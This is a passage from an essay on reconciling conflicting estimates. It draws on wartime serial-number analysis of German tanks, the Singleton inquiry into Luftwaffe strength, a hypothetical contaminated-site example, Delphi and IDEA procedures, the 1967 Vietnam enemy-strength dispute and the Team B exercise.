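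The analysts detected the gaps from the last two digits. If factories had used every number, about 25% of the sample should have fallen in each quarter of the blocks. For the Mark II tank, 42% fell in the lowest quarter, followed by 33%, 15% and 10%. The team used such percentages to work out how full the blocks were. A rough calculation, which assumes that factories always filled the lowest quarter, puts the other quarters at 79%, 36% and 24% full, and the blocks as a whole at about 60% full. Ignoring the gaps would make the estimate for the Mark II about two-thirds too high.

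Engine serial numbers provided a check on the chassis estimates, because engines were numbered separately and a mistake about the chassis blocks would not affect them. The team later found that gearboxes were even better, because each type of tank used gearboxes numbered in only one or two unbroken series. The team could then update its estimates with only one or two new tanks, and by January 1945 the Allies knew how many Mark V tanks Germany had built in November 1944.

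### The textbook formula

Statisticians know a simplified version of this work as the German tank problem. The tanks are numbered from 1 to an unknown total N, and an army captures k of them at random. If the highest number it finds is m, the standard estimate of N is:

m(1 + 1/k) − 1

The total, N, must be at least m, the highest captured number, and is probably somewhat higher. The numbers up to m include k captured ones and m − k missing ones, so the average gap of missing numbers before each captured one is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. There is probably a similar gap above m, so the formula adds the average gap to m. Over many random captures, the estimates average exactly N.

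Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* gives an example with 15 captured tanks, the highest numbered 242. The estimate is 242 + 242/15 − 1, or about 257, and the true total in the example is 271. An error of 14 is normal for a sample of this size, because the estimate's standard deviation is about 16, from the formula √((N − k)(N + 1)/(k(k + 2))), where N is the true total and k is the number captured. Doubling the average serial number and subtracting one is simpler, but here it gives 236, which is impossible because the army has captured number 242.

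The chassis numbers had gaps and several starting points, so Scientific American's claim that the Allies used "precisely this method" does not describe the work on them well. The analysts also needed to know how many tanks Germany was making each year, which they could not calculate from the formula without dates.

The team came closest to the formula when it studied wheels. Shortly before D-Day, army intelligence was worried by rumours that Germany was building large numbers of Panther (Mark V) tanks. The team examined two, one captured in Sicily and one handed over by the Russians. Each had 48 wheels with rubber tyres, and each tyre showed the number of the mould that had shaped it. On the tank from Sicily, one firm's tyres had mould numbers up to 77. The team had about 20 of these tyres and estimated that the firm owned about 80 moulds, close to the 79.9 given by the formula.

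The team used two methods to estimate tank production from the number of wheel moulds. It asked British manufacturers how many wheels a mould could produce and subtracted an allowance for spares. It also looked at how many moulds existed for other types of tank whose output it knew from serial numbers. Both methods gave about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, provided that tank assembly was keeping up with the wheel factories' capacity. The actual figure was 276. But the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because both methods relied on the same mould counts and neither could show that all the moulds were in use.

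### Averaging would have made the tank estimates worse

Popular accounts give different totals for German tank production, so the monthly comparison in the 1947 article is the safest source. It compares the serial-number estimates with the combined Allied estimate, as printed in Munitions Record No. 24 on 10 August 1942, and with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry. The last column adds the simple average of the two estimates.

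| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional estimate | German records | Average of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 | 585 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 | 897 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 | 939 |

In June 1941 the two estimates bracketed the true figure of 271 tanks, but the conventional estimate was off by 1,279 and the other by 27. Averaging two such estimates improves on the better one only when the larger error is less than three times the smaller. Here the average is off by 626. A weighted average would reach 271 only if the conventional estimate had a weight of 2%. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by a large factor, is 615, still more than double the true figure. In June 1940 both estimates were too high, so giving the conventional one any weight would have increased the error.

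Nobody could have made this choice in June 1941, because the serial-number figures were produced later. The team began work in 1943 and had access to captured documents about tanks built years earlier, while the agencies behind the Munitions Record made their August 1942 estimate before the month was half over. The table is therefore somewhat unfair to the agencies.

Hindsight cannot explain most of the difference, though. When the team issued its first tank report, the accepted estimate of all the tanks Germany had ever built was still about 40,000. The report put the total at no more than 14,000. Averaging the two would have given about 27,000, nearly twice the better estimate.

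Allied planners could tell which estimate was better without the German records. The serial-number team could compare chassis numbers with engine numbers, and its method had already passed several tests on tyres. The conventional estimate had no comparable check. Its supporters could cite factory reports, but these would have supported almost any number.

### Mistakes the serial numbers did not prevent

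Ruggles and Brodie favour the new method but also describe its failures. The most instructive involved the V-1, the flying bomb that Germany launched against London in 1944. The numbering of the finished bombs was too complicated for the available sample, so the team counted components such as air grids and fuel controls. The results were consistent and implied that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, but the real number was probably no more than 6,000.

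The factories had made the components, but a shortage of sheet metal had slowed the assembly of the bombs. Counting another component would not have revealed this, because every component count relied on the assumption that assembly kept pace with parts. The team had better evidence of a problem in the mismatch between its estimates and the known rate of launches, but it could not explain the discrepancy during the war.

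The team underestimated production of assault guns, which the Germans mounted on tank chassis, by 71% for 1942 and 62% for 1943, because the people collecting markings in the field neglected these vehicles in favour of tanks. One collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy". The team's separate estimates for the guns themselves contradicted its vehicle figures and reflected the true level of production. The analysts knew that the vehicle estimates were doubtful but still did not adopt the gun figures.

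### The dispute over the German air force

The British Air Ministry was responsible for all estimates of aircraft production, so the embassy team did not work on aircraft markings. By 1943 the ministry had already been through a long dispute about German air strength.

According to Churchill's *The Grand Alliance* (1950), one such comparison began in December 1940, when German bombers were attacking British cities at night and he asked the Air Ministry how much the German air force could grow by the spring. He told the ministry's intelligence branch to stay in touch with Frederick Lindemann, the physicist who advised him and ran his Statistical Branch. Churchill and Lindemann then compared the Air Ministry's figures with those of the Ministry of Economic Warfare, which studied German industry, and found that the two sets were inconsistent.

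Air intelligence believed that on 1 May 1940 the Germans had about 6,000 front-line aircraft, roughly three times as many as Britain. In December the Air Ministry still thought the Germans had about two and a half times British strength. The Ministry of Economic Warfare had estimated how many aircraft German factories were producing, and Churchill calculated that this output could not support a front line much larger than 3,000 aircraft.

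Churchill's calculation started with the Royal Air Force, which had about 2,100 front-line aircraft. In eight months of heavy fighting, deliveries had been just enough to maintain that number. After setting aside aircraft for training, he estimated that the RAF was losing and replacing about 700 operational aircraft a month, a third of its front line. German factories were delivering about 1,500 aircraft a month, of which some 1,100 were operational types. If the Germans were losing aircraft at the same rate as the British, a force of 6,000 would lose 2,000 in the first month and receive only 1,100. Churchill worked out that it would have fewer than 4,000 left after four months.

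An air force stops shrinking when its losses equal its deliveries. If it loses a fraction λ of its aircraft each month and receives P new ones, it settles at P/λ aircraft. With 1,100 deliveries a month and a loss rate of one third, the German front line would settle at 3,300. At two-fifths, the loss rate of British bomber squadrons, it would settle at 2,750. In a minute of 13 December, Churchill used a higher figure for German production, 1,800 aircraft a month, including 400 for training. Even that could support a front line of only 4,200, twice the British number.

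### What could explain a gap of 3,000 aircraft

If the Air Ministry was right about the front line, some other number had to be wrong. German factories might have been producing almost twice as much as the Ministry of Economic Warfare believed, or the Germans might have been losing only about 18% of their front line a month, roughly half the British rate. Churchill considered such a low loss rate unlikely, since British estimates put German battle losses at more than twice Britain's.

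The Germans might also have been using up a large reserve. To keep 6,000 aircraft in the front line, they would have needed to take 900 a month out of storage, or 7,200 over the eight months. Churchill argued that prewar production had been too low to build such a reserve, and that building one would have been wasteful because stored aircraft soon go out of date. He also thought that 400 training aircraft a month were too few to train replacement pilots for such a large force, since the RAF was using about 500 for a much smaller one.

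He suggested three possible explanations. The Ministry of Economic Warfare might be badly wrong about production, in which case the Germans had made surprisingly little effort at Dunkirk and in the Battle of Britain. The Germans might have misled air intelligence, perhaps deliberately, as the British would later mislead them through double agents. Finally, at least a third of the units that air intelligence had identified might be something like the British units that trained crews on operational aircraft, rather than front-line units.

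This last explanation could account for much of the gap but not all of it, since removing a third of 6,000 leaves 4,000. The assumed size of each unit could account for more. To estimate strength from a list of units, an analyst must decide how many aircraft each one contains and whether to include its reserves. The RAF's official first-line figures left out an immediate reserve of four or five aircraft per squadron. Including a reserve of four would make a squadron of sixteen 25% larger. Suppose air intelligence had overcounted every German unit by that proportion, as well as counting the training units. Correcting both errors would reduce 6,000 to 3,200, close to the figure from production. This is only an illustration, but it shows that differences in definition could explain the whole dispute.

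The public had the same difficulty. In April 1941 *In the Air* reported Major Oliver Stewart's explanation of why published estimates of German air strength ranged from 3,000 to about 50,000 aircraft. He said some people had confused the number ready for battle with the total, which includes reserves.

### Did the two ministries use the same intelligence?

The two estimates used different evidence. Air intelligence identified German units, and the Ministry of Economic Warfare studied production. The comparison was worthwhile because a mistake in a list of squadrons would not affect a count of aircraft leaving factories.

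Churchill calculated the figure of 3,000 from the production estimate, a British loss rate and air intelligence's estimate of 400 training aircraft a month, so it was not an independent count of the front line. If air intelligence had overestimated the number of trainers, the calculation would have underestimated the front line. A wrong assumption about losses would also have affected the result, even if the evidence from the factories was good.

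It is less clear whether the ministries relied on the same agents, prisoners or intercepted messages. Churchill calls their figures "quite separate", but he was writing in 1950, when Britain's wartime codebreaking was still secret. There was little separation within the Air Ministry. Cox writes in *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence* that a single sub-section, AI3b, dealt with all information about Germany, including its order of battle. The safest conclusion is that the two estimates were partly independent, because they had different starting points but shared some inputs and possibly some sources.

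### Mr Justice Singleton's inquiry

Churchill spent four hours with officers from both sides in early December. He could not decide who was right, and thought the truth was probably midway between them. He proposed that the two branches hold a joint inquiry under an impartial chairman used to weighing evidence and questioning witnesses. He chose Mr Justice Singleton, a judge who had been a gunner in an earlier war and had recently investigated bomb-sights for him. Churchill gave both branches his calculation as a starting point and told them that every fact in it was open to question.

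Singleton had to establish Germany's air strength and compare it with Britain's. On 3 January 1941 he reported to Churchill on how to make the comparison (Singleton, 1941), and the next day Lindemann (1941) sent Churchill comments on an interim report. An error in the British figures would distort the ratio as much as an error in the German ones. On 20 January Lindemann (1941) drafted a minute to the Secretary of State for Air about the importance of knowing accurately how many aircraft the RAF had.

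Singleton presented his final report on 21 January. He concluded that the German air force was stronger than the British by about four to three. The Air Ministry's intelligence branch still thought this was too low, and the Ministry of Economic Warfare still thought it was too high, but they now agreed on much, and the government adopted Singleton's ratio. Churchill did not print the detailed statistics in his memoirs. He explained that both air forces divided their aircraft into categories such as establishment, total, "operationally fit" and "front line", and that these categories were different, arbitrary and variable.

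According to Churchill, the British learned after the war that the true ratio had been nearer three to two. Singleton's estimate was therefore about 11% too low. If the British front line was still around 2,100, his ratio implied 2,800 German aircraft, the postwar ratio 3,150, and the Air Ministry's December ratio 5,250. These conversions are rough because the categories were so unclear, but the inquiry clearly removed most of the Air Ministry's error.

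Churchill first guessed that the truth lay midway between the two estimates. The calculation from production implied a German advantage of about 1.4 to 1, and the Air Ministry believed it was 2.5 to 1. The midpoint is almost 2 to 1, which was about 30% too high. This was more accurate than the Air Ministry's figure, but less accurate than Singleton's or the calculation from production. Singleton's error was in the more dangerous direction, however, because it made the Germans look weaker than they were, and Churchill found the report encouraging.

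Some of the apparent correction was also a real change in German strength. Churchill says the Germans had more than twice as many aircraft as Britain at the start of the Battle of France in May 1940. The ratio had fallen by December, so the inquiry does not prove that air intelligence was wrong by as much in May as in December.

The arguments continued after the inquiry. On 10 June 1941, Lindemann (1941) gave Churchill a summary of the figures the Air Ministry accepted for the two air forces, along with several points he considered doubtful. Disputes remained on 28 June, when Lindemann (1941), by then Lord Cherwell, suggested that the Air Staff's figures were generally reliable.

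### Why the remedies differed

The estimates of tanks and aircraft, which were far too high, had a similar weakness because both relied on assumptions to turn a list of units into a number of machines. One conventional way of estimating tank production started from the German order of battle and assumed that units needed a standard amount of equipment. Air intelligence also started from a list of units, some of which may not have belonged in the front line.

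The calculation used to challenge the Air Ministry also relied on British experience, a practice Ruggles and Brodie criticised in the conventional production estimates. The practice worked better for aircraft because the loss rate came from the same months of fighting, and because estimated factory output limited the possible size of the German force. Churchill's paper set out each assumption separately, so the officers could challenge the loss rate without arguing about the whole estimate.

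An inquiry like Singleton's would probably have helped less with tanks. In 1942 a judge could have shown that there was little evidence for 1,550 tanks a month. But he could not have used contradictory factory reports alone to work out that the true figure was about 340; somebody had to collect the serial numbers.

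## How should two conflicting estimates be reconciled?

Suppose the director's teams report 60 and 110 tonnes. At least one team is badly wrong, but she still has to decide whether to evacuate the neighbours. *Reconciliation* means turning two estimates into one judgement or explaining why they differ. She could average the figures, weight them by the teams' past records, choose one, act on the more alarming one, or find out what causes the 50-tonne gap before combining them.

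### Average, weight or choose?

Averaging the two estimates gives 85 tonnes. Averaging works well when the teams are about equally precise and their biases are small or opposite, but it fails when one estimate is far worse than the other, as the conventional tank estimates were, or when the teams measured different things. If the drillers estimated the solvent in the soil today and the records team estimated all the solvent that ever entered it, 85 tonnes is not an estimate of either amount.

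The director could instead weight the estimates by each team's past accuracy. If the drillers' errors have typically been half the size of the records team's, and the two are unrelated, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 70 tonnes. These weights only make sense if the new site resembles the old ones, because a team that was accurate on sand may do badly on clay. Records of bias also go out of date. If the drillers used to report too little but have since fixed their laboratory, still adjusting their figures upward introduces a new error.

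Soll and Larrick (2009) found that averaging two estimates is more effective than choosing between them in a wide range of common situations. They compared the two strategies using a model called PAR, which stands for the probability of spotting the better judge, the difference in the judges' accuracy, and the redundancy of their information. They note that people who revise an estimate after hearing someone else's tend to use one of these strategies. Many people would choose the estimate from the team they trust more.

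Even when one team is much better, choosing between the two estimates is hard to get right. If the teams are unbiased and their errors are independent, with typical sizes of 10 and 20 tonnes, the director has to pick the better team about 92% of the time to match the mean squared error of averaging. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.6, she has to pick the better team only about 72% of the time.

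Larrick and Soll suspected that people are reluctant to average two estimates because they believe the result is only as accurate as the average judge, so averaging seems to guarantee mediocrity. In their experiments, this belief was common across a range of tasks. It is wrong whenever the true value lies between the two estimates, as it does when the estimates are 60 and 110 tonnes and the site holds 100.

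### Acting on the more alarming figure

An underestimate could leave families living above a poisoned site, so the director may prefer to act on 110 tonnes. This is reasonable if she fears that one team has missed something and if a needless evacuation would do little harm. But the higher figure is a poor estimate. If the two teams are unbiased and independent, and their errors follow a bell curve with σ = 10 tonnes, the higher figure is on average σ/√π, or 5.6 tonnes, too high. Its typical error is 10 tonnes, the same as one team's. With ten such teams, the highest figure would be about 15 tonnes too high on average, so hiring more teams would make an unchanged site look more dangerous.

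Averaging the two figures and adding 5.6 tonnes gives her the same caution as taking the higher figure, with less variation. The result is too low 21% of the time, compared with 25% for the higher figure. She can also set the margin according to how much worse an underestimate would be than an overestimate. If the teams know that she always uses the higher figure, a team that wants an evacuation has an incentive to exaggerate.

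### Tracing the gap to its inputs

The director could also ask both teams for their calculations. She could then replace one team's inputs with the other's, one at a time, to see how much of the gap each input explains.

Suppose she discovers that the drillers' laboratory loses a fifth of the solvent before weighing it. Correcting for this raises their estimate from 60 to 75 tonnes. She also discovers that the records team counted 35 tonnes of deliveries that never arrived. Removing these lowers its estimate from 110 to 75 tonnes, so the two errors explain the whole gap.

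But the site holds 100 tonnes. Both teams missed the 25-tonne pit because they relied on the faulty site plan. She had no reason to check the plan, because it did not contribute to the gap. The plain average of 85 was closer to the truth than the corrected figure, because the phantom deliveries happened to offset part of the missing pit. She was right to correct the errors she found, since she can't rely on such luck. But tracing a gap only finds errors that the teams don't share, so she also has to check the inputs they have in common.

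This approach requires teams that can explain how they reached their estimates. An intelligence service may refuse to reveal an agent, and an expert may be unable to say why a reading looked wrong. The approach also takes time, so if the director has to decide tonight, she may have to average the figures, add a margin and investigate the difference afterwards.

### When the estimates are warnings

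Sometimes each team reports only whether a site is dangerous. Averaging a yes and a no is not much use, so the director has to decide whether to act when either team raises an alarm or only when both do.

Suppose each team misses 20% of dangerous sites and raises a false alarm at 10% of safe ones. If their misses are independent, both teams miss a dangerous site 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the chance that both miss is:

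m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each team has a chance m of missing a dangerous site, the chance that both miss it is m² + ρm(1 − m), where ρ is the correlation between the teams' results across dangerous sites, counting a miss as 1 and a detection as 0. With m = 0.2, this chance is 4% if ρ = 0 and 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12% if ρ = 0.5. The same formula gives the chance that both teams raise a false alarm at a safe site, with m as the false-alarm rate and ρ as the correlation between false alarms across safe sites.

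| The director acts when | Dangers missed (ρ = 0) | False alarms (ρ = 0) | Dangers missed (ρ = 0.5) | False alarms (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her only team raises an alarm | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| either team raises an alarm | 4% | 19% | 12% | 14.5% |
| both teams raise an alarm | 36% | 1% | 28% | 5.5% |

The best rule also depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose 20 sites in every 1,000 are dangerous and the teams' errors are independent. Acting on either alarm catches about 19 of the 20 but causes 186 needless evacuations. Requiring both catches about 13 and causes 10. Acting on either alarm therefore causes about 28 more needless evacuations for each extra danger it catches. The director should act on either alarm if missing one danger is worse than 28 needless evacuations, and otherwise require both. A correlation of 0.5 for both kinds of error would leave this threshold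 at 28 but halve the differences in dangers caught and needless evacuations between the two rules.

She can treat a split result as provisional and, if she can afford a third team, send it only to the sites where the first two disagree. They would disagree about 183 of the 1,000 sites, of which only six or seven would be dangerous. A site with a split result therefore has a 3.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2% before anyone looked and 57% where both teams raise an alarm.

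### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Putting the two teams in a room and asking them to agree may not improve the estimate. Lorenz and colleagues tested a weak form of this by letting some participants see the average of the others' answers, or the full list, between attempts at the same question. These participants' answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

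The results were more encouraging in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, where participants in groups of six estimated proportions or counted objects on a screen. They answered in three rounds and could see the others' answers between rounds. In the proportions game, the median participant's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, on a scale of 0 to 100.

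These results are compatible, because individual estimates can improve while their average stays the same. Suppose the director's teams compare figures and each moves halfway towards the midpoint, to 72.5 and 97.5 tonnes. Both estimates are now closer to the true 100, but their average is still 85. Her combined estimate is no more accurate, and the gap that she could have used to spot a problem has shrunk from 50 tonnes to 25.

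People also tend to dismiss the estimates that differ most from their own, which are the ones that should worry them most. In experiments described in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, participants gave an estimate, saw two, four or eight other opinions, and then revised their estimate. They gained substantially from the advice but heavily discounted distant opinions. Two teams whose estimates differ by 50 tonnes may therefore be the wrong people to reconcile them.

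However, people can exchange reasons as well as numbers in a discussion. Minson (2011) cites evidence against the popular belief that two heads are better than one, but much of it comes from pairs who exchanged only estimates or from people responding to an adviser. In a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, a researcher on human reasoning cites Minson's work to argue that pairs combine opinions very well if they can also exchange reasons. If the drillers hear only "110", all they can do is move towards it, but if they also hear that the records team counted every delivery note as a delivery, which the two totals don't show, they can ask whether anyone checked the gatehouse log.

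When two estimates conflict, the reasons behind them are more useful than displays of confidence. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites research in which people's predictions got worse after they learned how confident others were. It also cites work in which groups outperformed their best individual members.

### Delphi and IDEA

Some organisations follow a formal procedure for collecting private estimates before any discussion. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the best-known one, Delphi, in the 1950s. A facilitator sends experts a questionnaire to answer privately, and returns an anonymous summary, usually the median and spread of the answers, often with some of the reasons behind them. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer,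 a senior person's estimate carries no extra weight.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows more discussion. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, along with the chance that the truth lies in that range. The facilitator shows the group all the answers without names. The experts then discuss what the question means, what evidence they have and why they differ, but they don't have to agree. Each gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually by averaging.

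Rowe, Wright and McColl's finding that feedback between rounds improved accuracy supports this approach. In the game about proportions, nearly all the improvement came after the first exchange, which suggests that one revision may be enough. That experiment measured individuals, though, and numerical feedback alone may just make people's estimates converge. The argument for IDEA therefore rests largely on the discussion. Neither procedure would reveal the pit unless one of the experts questioned the site plan. Whichever procedure the director uses, she should keep the first-round estimates so she can later check whether the discussion helped.

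### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

Delphi and IDEA only work if participants are free to change their figures. In 1967, the US military command in Saigon and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to agree on the size of the enemy force in South Vietnam, but the command's officers had orders not to exceed a certain total. Harold Ford, who had worked in the CIA's estimates office, gives the agency's side in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, which the CIA published. Ford thinks the CIA's analysts were closer to the truth, but he also criticises the agency for giving way.

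In May 1967 the command put the enemy's strength at 292,000. The CIA told the State Department that it was probably about 500,000, and Sam Adams, the agency's most persistent researcher on the subject, had estimated it at 600,000. Both sides broadly accepted the figures for regular units but disagreed about the irregulars, who included guerrillas and part-time village militias called self-defence forces.

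The command counted 112,760 irregulars, a figure it had not changed for over a year and a half. George Allen, a CIA analyst who had earlier worked for military intelligence, said the command was still using a guess his team had made in Saigon in early 1962. The CIA's estimates office thought captured documents pointed to 250,000 to 300,000. Substituting the CIA's figure raises the command's total from 292,000 to between 429,000 and 479,000, so this one input explains most of the gap.

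The two channels also used partly different sources. The command relied heavily on South Vietnamese reports, prisoner interrogations and documents with a low classification. CIA analysts also used intercepted enemy radio signals, which the command generally left out of its count.

Some of the command's arguments were reasonable. Its officers said that part-time forces were hard to classify, that there was little good intelligence on them, and that they mattered little in battle. An analyst might well leave village militias out of an estimate of how many battalions could attack a city, but would need to include them when estimating how much of the countryside the government could control. The CIA's Saigon station suggested a different approach. It estimated that the Viet Cong, the communist forces in the South, could draw on 2.5 to 3 million people in areas they controlled. The station thought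 it misleading to compare the numbers of soldiers, because some of these people did jobs that uniformed troops did on the allied side.

However, the command's figure also depended on how it expected the press to react. In August General Creighton Abrams, its deputy commander, warned that including the self-defence forces would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, after the command had been telling reporters it was 299,000. He feared that journalists would draw a gloomy conclusion. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's count, had told Allen privately in July that he also believed the figure was about 500,000, but that his superiors would not allow a total above 300,000.

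Officials tried several of the usual remedies. After the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained about contradictory statistics in January, representatives of the command, the CIA and other agencies met in Honolulu and agreed on definitions and methods for about 15 questions. The command's estimates did not change. In April the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the CIA for its own regular assessments of enemy strength, which gave him a second channel. In June the agency's director, Richard Helms, told the analysts they had to agree on a figure for a special national estimate.

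In September Helms sent his assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon with a team of analysts. Carver reported that the command would not accept a total above 298,000. With that limit, the process, which Adams called "rug bazaar bargaining", could not settle the categories on their merits, because the officers would have had to offset any soldiers they added to one category with cuts to another.

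Carver gave way after three days. The agreement of 14 September put the enemy's military strength at 249,000, listed 85,000 political workers separately, and gave no figure for the self-defence forces. The two published numbers add up to 334,000, above the command's ceiling, so the officers had also conceded something. But because the numbers were listed separately, they could still quote a total below 300,000.

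Those involved disagreed about whether Helms ordered the compromise. Adams remembered a cable that left the team no choice, while Carver said he proposed the deal himself. Helms later said he did not remember sending such an order, but that he had wanted agreed figures and did not care which ones.

The change of categories made the enemy seem to shrink. The estimate of July 1966 had given 285,000 to 305,000 troops. The new one, published on 13 November 1967, gave 118,000 regulars and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, or at most 208,000. The analysts explained in the text that the categories had changed and the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger, but few senior readers would have looked beyond the table at the front. The analysts could have prevented this misunderstanding by recalculating the 1966 figure under the new definitions.

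Less than three months later, the communists attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Carver still defended the agreed figures, arguing that the enemy's inability to follow up the offensive showed the figures were roughly right. R. Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's analysis at the time, also defended the compromise. He thought it would have been intellectually dishonest to insist on a higher number that rested on "spongy" evidence and a complex method.

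Smith had a point about the evidence, but he could have given a wide range, say 300,000 to 500,000, instead of leaving the militias out. Carver's argument is weaker, since an army can fail to sustain an offensive for many reasons besides its size. The command's own officers also undermined its case. Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended the 300,000 figure in Saigon, later admitted to Allen that he had never believed it. Hawkins and his former superior, General Joseph McChristian, gave similar testimony in a libel case that General William Westmoreland, the wartime commander, brought against CBS. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that the trial led to the release of a huge amount of information about the dispute.

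### Team A and Team B

Nine years later Graham took part in another dispute over enemy strength, and this time he sided with those who thought the official estimate was too low. In 1975 a board of outside advisers told President Ford that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. The agencies' joint report, a National Intelligence Estimate, could affect billions of dollars of defence spending. The board wanted a competing analysis. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed.

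Team A, the agencies' own analysts, competed against three B Teams, although people usually describe this as a contest with a single Team B. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), two of the B Teams studied technical questions and one studied Soviet objectives. The Harvard professor Richard Pipes led the team on objectives, and CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Graham as present on 18 August.

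Pipes's team, Team B, had twelve weeks and largely the same data as the agencies. Its declassified report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), describes the team's task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. The report also acknowledges that the organisers deliberately chose members with a "more somber view" of the threat.

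Both sides saw that the Soviet Union was building many missiles, but they disagreed about their purpose. Pipes's team accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. American planners saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so official analysts tended to treat Soviet missiles as a deterrent. The team relied more on Soviet military writing, which it took to mean that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Soviet bomb shelters and hardened command posts fit both views, since they could be preparations for war or a way to deter an attack by being able to survive it and strike back.

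On some questions, the team's assumptions left little room for contrary evidence. According to the official estimate, the Soviet Union had little chance of tracking American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. The team replied that, given how much the Soviets had spent, the absence of a working system was "difficult to understand", and suggested that they might already have deployed one. By this reasoning, the Soviets could have succeeded even if no system had been found. However, the team did call for a neutral scientific review and claimed only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero.

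### Was Team B a fair test?

The Senate committee thought outside criticism was legitimate and judged that the two technical teams had contributed constructively and engaged with each other's arguments. It was more critical of the objectives exercise, concluding that the choice of members had determined the outcome in advance. The agencies had made matters worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate well-known experts. One-sided details also leaked to the press.

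Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. He pointed out that the Defense Department already had more people on Team A than the CIA did, and that any agency could record its dissent. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick people who had disagreed with earlier estimates, since the purpose was to discover why those estimates had gone wrong. Senator Malcolm Wallop added that past estimates had repeatedly been too low, predicting first that the Soviets would not build as many missiles as the United States, and then that they would not build many more than the United States. He also objected that the committee could not assess the quality of the estimates while refusing to judge which was correct.

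*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) makes that judgement easier. It draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry, which include missile test results and deployment plans. The table compares these records with official American estimates. Accuracy is given as the radius within which half the warheads should land, so a smaller figure means a more dangerous missile.

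| Quantity | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first Soviet missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 470 m before Team B, about 400 m after | 650–700 m |
| Accuracy of the improved versions tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–400 m |
| Blast pressure the silos could withstand | 5,000 psi, in some estimates up to 25,000 | 1,500 psi at most |
| Warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles | about 10,000 by 1988 | plan for 6,200–6,500 throughout the 1980s |

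Only the first row compares estimates from before and after the exercise. The agencies had already overstated the missiles' accuracy by 180 to 230 metres. After Team B challenged them, they lowered their estimate of the miss distance by another 70 metres, which made the error larger. The average of the old and new figures, 435 metres, would also have been too low. According to Podvig, the revision was not significant in itself, but it contributed to later estimates that most American missile silos would soon be vulnerable to a Soviet attack. He calculates that the Soviet force was credited in 1981 with a capability it barely reached a decade later.

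Some of Team B's own predictions can also be checked. It expected work on the SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile, to "continue apace", but Podvig reports that the Soviets found the missile unsatisfactory and agreed to eliminate it in arms-control talks. The team was right that American intelligence had seriously underestimated Soviet military spending, as new evidence showed that the 1970 budget had been twice the American estimate. But it went on to argue that only technical problems or production capacity would limit Soviet nuclear forces, not the needs of the civilian economy. Podvig found that the cost of converting silos was apparently the main limit on how many of the new missiles the Soviets deployed.

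The evidence on intentions is less direct. Podvig argues that Soviet planners prioritized surviving an attack. They invested in mobile missiles and early warning, and did not deploy guided warheads that would have made their missiles much more accurate. After the Cold War, senior Soviet officers also said they had not sought the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first. Podvig accepts that intentions are harder to judge than missile accuracy, and he does not describe the Soviet programme as benign. He thinks bureaucratic inertia drove much of it.

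These figures also seem to weaken Wallop's argument from the agencies' track record. The agencies may well have underestimated Soviet forces in the 1960s, but by the second half of the 1970s they were predicting 6,500 to 9,000 warheads. The low end of that range was already at the high end of what the Soviets planned, so raising the estimates to correct for the old bias would have made them less accurate.

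Team B still has supporters. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation, still affect American assessments. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an internal draft from February 1977, asked whether the report might be a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The criticism of mirror-imaging seems useful, because it forced analysts to defend an assumption they had rarely stated. But CIA's *Watching the Bear* faults the estimates for rarely allowing for Soviet plans changing in response to American actions, whereas Team B had complained that they treated Soviet programmes as mainly a reaction to American ones.

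The Team B exercise could not show how much of the disagreement came from the evidence, because the organisers had chosen the team's members for their views. They could have tested this by giving the same data to another team whose members thought the official estimates were too alarming. If that team had estimated a much smaller threat, the president would have known that the data could support very different estimates.

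## How can one error look like independent confirmation?

When two estimates conflict, the director knows that at least one is wrong. She gets no such warning if the same mistaken story reaches her twice and she takes the second report as confirmation of the first.

Suppose the director thought there was a 20% chance of drums behind the boiler house before she heard the neighbour's story about the lorries. She judges that the neighbour would be four times as likely to tell this story if it were true as if it were false. The next day, the records team tells her that "a local source" describes drums behind the boiler house.

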